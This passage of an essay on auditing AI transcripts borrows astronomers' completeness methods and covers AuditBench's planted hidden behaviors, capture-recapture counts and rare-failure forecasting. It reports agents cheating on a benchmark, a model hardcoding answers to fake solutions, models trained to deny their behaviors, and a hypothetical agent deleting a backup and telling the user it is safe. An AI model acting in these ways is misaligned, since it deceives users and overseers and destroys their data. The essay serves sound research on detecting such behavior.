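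Auditors can easily keep severe behaviors they have seen only once on file, with the full transcript and a note of what they tried. A second case may turn up months later in a different setting. Bell connected two sightings of the pulsar's "scruff" from memory, but an auditing team whose members change needs a written record.

### Making claims checkable

Other people should be able to check how auditors reached a conclusion, particularly when a language model did much of the analysis. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents make subtle mistakes when they analyze transcripts. They may misread the data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that support a misleading story, and readers can't see these mistakes in the final report.

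Transluce released analysis plans for Docent in June 2026 to deal with this. A plan is a short program that specifies which transcripts Docent selects and what it asks a language model about them. A web page shows each query, question and result, so a person can see what the agent is about to do and approve it. The user's settings determine whether steps need approval, and some users may let every step run automatically.

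In Transluce's demonstration, Claude Code wrote a plan to look for cheating on SWE-rebench, a programming benchmark. A query selected 200 successful runs, and GPT-5.5 scored each for suspicious behavior. The team found cases of cheating in about 15 minutes. Readers of the plan can see that it excludes failed runs, so the result can't show how often agents cheated and still failed. A summary that reported only "cheating in 200 runs" might leave this out.

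For the notes an agent left for its successor, a plan could list the 10,000 transcripts the auditors searched, exactly what they asked the judge, and where each of the 40 notes appears. A skeptical reader could then check some of the 40 transcripts that the judge flagged and some of the 9,960 that it did not.

A plan makes mistakes easier to find, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. Rerunning the plan isn't necessarily an independent check. According to Transluce's documentation, Docent reuses stored results for any step that hasn't changed, so an identical plan will return the same answers without running the judge again. A second team should use a different judge or reword the question.

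### A ranking for AI candidates

Auditors with a long list of candidates could adapt the Danish telescope's rule. The following is a proposal, and its numbers are invented:

priority = severity × reach × novelty / cost of the next check.

Severity is 1 for an annoyance, 10 for something that makes people lose time or money, and 100 for serious harm that is hard to reverse. Reach is 1 for a single case, 3 for several similar cases, and 10 for a behavior that appears in many settings. Novelty is 1 if a test already covers the behavior, 2 if it is a known behavior in a new setting, and 3 if nobody on the team has heard of it. Effort is the number of hours a person would spend on the next check only, since its result may make later checks unnecessary.

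Suppose a collection of 10,000 transcripts contains two candidates. In 300 transcripts, on all sorts of subjects, the model recommends a cup of tea. In one other, an agent asked to free up disk space deletes the only backup and tells the user that the backup is safe.

| | Cup of tea | Deleted backup |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1 | 100 |
| Reach | 10 | 1 |
| Novelty | 3 | 2 |
| Cost of next check | 1 hour | 4 hours |
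| Priority | 30 | 50 |

The auditors investigate the backup deletion first, even though it happened only once. They spend four hours setting up 300 reruns, and the agent never deletes the backup again. The next step, building variations of the task, would take 20 hours, so the deletion's priority drops to 10. The auditors then turn to the tea phrase, count how often it appears in another model's transcripts, and perhaps report it to the developer as a harmless habit.

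The deleted backup is excluded for now but not rejected. If two similar deletions appear in next month's transcripts, its reach will rise to 3 and its priority to 30, and it may then seem worth 20 hours of work.

The result depends heavily on the scales. If severity ran only from 1 to 10, the deleted backup would start with a priority of 5 and the tea would come first. A team can't calculate how many tics are as bad as one lost backup, so it should agree on the scales before it sees the candidates. It might also give every candidate of the highest severity at least one quick check, whatever its score.

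## Estimating what a search has missed

A ranking can only order the candidates that a search has found. Suppose auditors have checked every candidate on their list and confirmed 36 kinds of strange behavior. Those 36 could be nearly all the kinds in the data or a small fraction of them, depending on the search's completeness, which is the share of what is there that the search would find. Astronomers measure completeness by adding fake objects to their data.

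### Fake stars in real images

*Calibrated and completeness-corrected optical stellar density maps of the Northern Galactic Plane* (2016) describes the usual procedure. The astronomers measured what a typical star looked like in an image, generated artificial stars to match, and added them at recorded positions. They then ran their normal software on the altered image and counted how many of the artificial stars appeared in its catalog. They repeated this at many levels of brightness to produce a completeness curve, which they used to correct their star counts. If the software recovers half of the artificial stars at some brightness and finds 300 real ones, the true number is probably about 600.

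The result depends on where the artificial sources are placed. *AzTEC/ASTE 1.1-mm Survey of the AKARI Deep Field South* (2010) added them one at a time, 1,000 at each brightness level, and recovered about half of them at 2.0 millijanskys (a unit of radio brightness). It kept them away from real sources, so this figure doesn't account for sources missed because of crowding. *The MWA Interestingly Deep AStrophysical (MIDAS) Survey* (2026) allowed artificial sources anywhere, including on top of real ones. In *Deeper detection limits in astronomical imaging using self-supervised spatiotemporal denoising* (2026), completeness for very distant galaxies peaked at about 78 percent because some objects overlapped.

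That team also tested detection and selection separately, since software can detect a galaxy that then fails the criteria for inclusion. If the software detects 80 percent of galaxies and half of those meet the criteria, the search is 40 percent complete.

Rubin's software includes a tool for such tests. According to *The LSST Science Pipelines Software*, the tool can add synthetic sources to single exposures or combined images, and it records whether each insertion succeeded. But astronomers can insert only what they can describe. In 1966, a year before the first pulsar was found, nobody would have thought to add one to a test recording.

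### Planted behaviors in AuditBench

Researchers can also plant behaviors in a model and count how many an auditor finds. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench for this purpose. They chose 14 behaviors. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular ones, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behavior in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, in two ways. The first method trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second trained it on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behavior.

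Many of the resulting models readily revealed their planted behaviors when asked, which would have made the exercise too easy. The team therefore trained them not to, either by having them imitate good replies or with KTO, which also uses bad replies. Combining 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two ways of training models not to reveal them gave 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the planted behavior. A run succeeded if another model judged any of the guesses correct. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

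| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

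In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text instead of replying to a user. The helper model was decisive because it wrote many varied prompts for the agent and ran them all. Without this help, the agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

The average also combines very different results for different behaviors. With Petri summaries, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with ordinary chat. But when the model withheld information to protect animals, the agent identified the behavior in only 37 of 64 runs with Petri summaries, compared with 60 with ordinary chat. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and the agent tended to pursue ideas drawn from them.

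Some failures resembled the astronomers' losses at the selection stage. One model grew steadily peppier during a conversation, and the Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent misread it as sycophancy. In another case, the model secretly faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder pointed to programming contests and their input formats, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the behavior.

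### Would natural behaviors be as easy to find?

The agent had advantages that a real auditor lacks. It knew there was something to find, it was allowed ten guesses, and someone who knew the answer could grade them. An auditor who makes ten guesses about an ordinary model has no known answer to check them against and may have to investigate all ten.

Planting a behavior can also leave traces that a natural one would not. Text completion with a helper succeeded 86.6 percent of the time on models trained on documents and then trained by imitation not to confess, probably because these models continued raw text with something like their training documents. The gains were modest on models trained on conversations, and mostly disappeared if the team had also used KTO. A habit that grows out of a reward signal, like the goblins, has no such documents for the model to reproduce. Sheshadri and colleagues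 add that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal activity, whereas natural behaviors may be more spread out.

The success rates may, however, be too low for harmless, visible habits. The AuditBench models had been trained to deny their behavior, while GPT-5.4 did not hide its goblins. Llama's own quirks were also still present, and an agent that reported one of these real but unplanted problems got no credit.

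Still, people wrote the list of 14, so these success rates may be a poor guide to behaviors that nobody thought of.

### Estimates from the search itself

Statisticians have ways to estimate what is missing from the results of the search alone, with nothing planted.

Start with a behavior that never appeared. If it occurs in a share p of transcripts, the chance of seeing none in n random transcripts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when

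p ≈ 3/n,

so an auditor who finds no cases in 10,000 transcripts can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.03 percent. In a service with a million conversations a day, that still allows up to 300 cases a day.

This limit applies to one behavior at a time. Suppose 1,000 behaviors each occur once in 10,000 transcripts on average. Each has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the sample, so the auditors would miss about 370 of them. Together, those 370 would turn up in nearly 4 percent of future transcripts.

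The codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate that combined share during the Second World War. In the form that Cohen and Sackrowitz (1990) study in *Admissibility of Estimators of the Probability of Unobserved Outcomes*, it is

chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why, take one transcript out of the collection and ask whether its behavior appears anywhere in the rest. It will be new only if that kind occurred once. If 12 kinds occurred once in 10,000 transcripts, then 12 of the 10,000 would have been new, or 0.12 percent. Another 10,000 transcripts should therefore add no more than about 12 kinds. The formula doesn't give the number of kinds still unseen, though. The same 0.12 percent could come from 12 kinds that each occur once in 10,000 transcripts or from 1,200 kinds that each occur once in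 a million.

With two separate searches, auditors can estimate the total. Suppose one search finds 30 kinds of behavior, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first search found 18 of the second's 24, or 75 percent. If that is a fair sample of its performance, its 30 kinds are 75 percent of everything:

total ≈ 30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

The two lists contain 36 different kinds, so about four remain unseen. Each search in effect tests the other's completeness, using real behaviors instead of planted ones.

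### Harwit's count of cosmic phenomena

The American astronomer Martin Harwit used this reasoning to estimate how much of the universe is left to discover. His *Physicists and astronomy* (1981) lists 43 "cosmic phenomena", from stars and comets to pulsars and gamma-ray bursts. He compared the phenomena astronomers had found with one kind of instrument with those they had independently rediscovered using a very different kind. *The Case Against Cosmology* likens this to two proofreaders comparing the errors they have found. In Astronomy's *Discovering the path to discovery* (2005), Harwit compares it to collecting baseball cards, where a collector who keeps getting duplicates must be close to a full set.

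Published estimates of the total differ quite a lot. *The cosmic toolkit for all possible observations* (Vanderburgh, 2021), a review of Harwit's last book on the subject, gives a total of 130 for 1981 and 90 for 2021, by which time 60 had been found. By those figures, the share found would have doubled from 33 to 67 percent. *Astronomy's upper bounds* (Moran, 2022), a review of the same book, puts the total at about 100, which would make the share found about 60 percent.

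In between, The Christian Science Monitor's *Are there many more astronomical discoveries out there?* reported an estimate of a tenth to a third from a paper by Harwit and Roger Hildebrand. Harwit (2003), in *The Growth of Astrophysical Understanding*, gave 30 or 40 percent, and the baseball-card article gives a third to a half. *The Case Against Cosmology* attributes a limit of 10 percent to Harwit, which fits only the bottom of Harwit and Hildebrand's range.

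The increase comes partly from new discoveries and partly from the lower total. If the total had stayed at 130, the 60 known phenomena would be 46 percent of it.

The estimated total is sensitive to small changes in the number of rediscoveries. If every phenomenon is equally likely to be discovered and discoveries follow the Poisson distribution, the standard one for independent chance events, a total of 130 implies that about 35 of the 43 listed phenomena were found with one kind of instrument and eight with more than one. If six had been rediscovered instead of eight, the estimate would be about 170, and if ten had, about 110. A disagreement over how to classify two phenomena would therefore change the estimate more than most of the discoveries since 1981.

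### Forecasting rare failures

The 3/n rule uses only whether a behavior occurred. Auditors can learn more by measuring how likely each prompt is to produce it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) does this with a prompt's "elicitation probability", the share of answers to it that show the behavior. A prompt that produces the behavior once in 1,000 answers has an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent, and a single try would almost certainly miss it.

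They found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If one prompt in n has a probability above p, then −log p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a probability of 0.01 percent, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 0.1 percent. With natural logarithms, −log p has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in n give 5.18 and 3.89, or probabilities of 0.56 percent for the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 and about 2 percent for the most dangerous in 100,000. In practice, the researchers fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores on a suitable scale and extended it.

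They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72 percent. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, which is the more dangerous error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

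Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, and their test prompts came from the same source as the prompts they were forecasting. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic prompts from real users, where the behavior was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one of the worse cases, which they picked as an illustration, it was off by a factor of about 60.

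The forecast fails badly if real use contains a rare kind of prompt that the sample lacks. If one prompt in 100 million sets off a failure, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while ten billion real prompts will include about 100. Curve fitting can't fix this if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose retraining the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, the retraining reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

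A related method estimates how often a model fails on one particular prompt. Failures can be rare enough that *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports prompts for which harmful answers appear only after 10,000 or more tries. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blend a model with a version of it that no longer refuses harmful requests. They measure the failure rate in blends where failure is common, then extend the trend back to the original model. This needed up to 30 times fewer samples than sampling the original model repeatedly. However, the altered version may fail differently. A commenter on their post imagined a model that occasionally calls users buffoons, while its altered version calls them numbskulls. The trend for "numbskull" would then miss most of the original model's insults.

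All of these methods need a judge or a formula that recognizes the failure in question, so they work only for known unknowns.

### Where the estimates go wrong

Estimates from a search's own results all assume that auditors sample from the same population they make claims about. Suppose 1 percent of test conversations are in Chinese, compared with 20 percent in real use, and that a behavior appears in 0.5 percent of Chinese conversations and nowhere else. The behavior has a 61 percent chance of never appearing in 10,000 test transcripts. Its rate in real use would be 0.1 percent, more than three times the 0.03 percent limit auditors would infer from finding no cases. The population also changes whenever the developer updates the model, and a model that recognizes tests may behave differently in them.

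Repeated runs can make a sample look larger than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 scenarios with ten runs each, a behavior that depends mainly on the scenario has had about 1,000 chances to appear, not 10,000, so the limit is closer to 0.3 percent.

Counting kinds also requires agreement about what counts as a separate kind. Harwit acknowledged that no unique definition of a cosmic phenomenon exists. The 1981 list counts quasars and superluminal sources (which seem to expand faster than light) separately, although the quasar 3C 273 is both. One of the 43 entries is "unidentified radio sources". The list also seems to have been revised, since Vanderburgh gives a later count of 60 phenomena, of which 22 were discovered after 1980, leaving 38 of the original 43. Vanderburgh calls the concepts vague and the statistical method problematic.

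Auditors would have the same trouble. If they describe three of the 18 shared behaviors differently and fail to match them, the overlap drops to 15, the estimated total rises from 40 to 48, and the estimated number unseen rises from four to nine. The f₁/n formula is even more sensitive to differences in description. If the descriptions are detailed enough, every oddity is unique, and the chance of finding something "new" depends mostly on how the auditors word their descriptions.

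The assumption of independent searches is the least likely to hold. Suppose both searches in the example use language models as judges, and there are another 20 kinds of behavior that every such judge labels routine. Neither search finds any of the 20, so the lists still contain 30 and 24 kinds with 18 in common, and the estimate is still 40. But the true total is 60, and the searches have missed 24 kinds instead of four.

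The estimate can be too low even when both searches have some chance of finding every kind of behavior. If each search has an 80 percent chance of finding each of 50 easy kinds and a 10 percent chance of finding each of 50 hard ones, then on average each finds 45 kinds, and they share 32.5. The formula gives a total of about 62, although there are 100. Both searches find mostly the same easy kinds, and this large overlap makes it look as if they have found nearly everything.

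AuditBench contains some evidence of shared blind spots. On the models trained with conversations and KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat. Astronomers' surveys have also shared a blind spot. Harwit (1997), in *The Prospects of Large Surveys in Astronomy*, points out that most surveys stop after a few years, and imagines a faint source that flares for one hour every century. If only ten such sources were visible in the galaxy, a flare would occur about once a decade, so two short surveys could both miss the flares and still agree perfectly.

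Searches can also overlap too little. If one search is good at finding deference and the other at finding concern for animals, as with Petri and ordinary chat, they will find fewer of the same behaviors than independent searches would, and the estimate will be too high. Researchers could check which error is larger by applying the formula to pairs of AuditBench tools, since they already know the total there is 14.

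### What an auditor can still claim

Auditors can make a fairly strong claim about a named behavior if they measure completeness on their own transcripts. They could borrow the astronomers' test directly by editing real transcripts to insert, say, 100 notes from an agent to its successor, then having the usual review process read them. Suppose it finds 60 of the inserted notes and no real ones among 10,000 random conversations. The limit becomes

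3 / (0.6 × 10,000) = 0.05 percent.

The auditors can then report that probably fewer than one in 2,000 conversations with this version of the model, in this period, contain such a note, provided that real notes are about as easy to spot as the inserted ones. Auditors can use inserted notes to measure what the review misses and runs on identical models, like Google DeepMind's, to measure what it reports falsely.

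Claims about kinds that nobody has described have to be weaker. Suppose two searches find 30 and 24 kinds, with 18 in common. If both rely on similar judges, it is more reasonable to say that "probably at least four" kinds remain than "about four", which is too confident. The auditors should also publish both lists and their rules for matching entries, so that others can recalculate the total.

A falling f₁/n is also useful, mainly as information about the search method. If the last 5,000 transcripts produced nothing new, reading another 5,000 in the same way probably won't produce much either. Harwit found that new astronomical instruments soon stop yielding discoveries. Between 1954 and 1979, astronomers made most of their major discoveries within five years of the arrival of the technique they needed, and none with instruments more than 25 years old. Auditors who stop finding new behaviors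 should therefore try a different kind of search before concluding that nothing is left to find.
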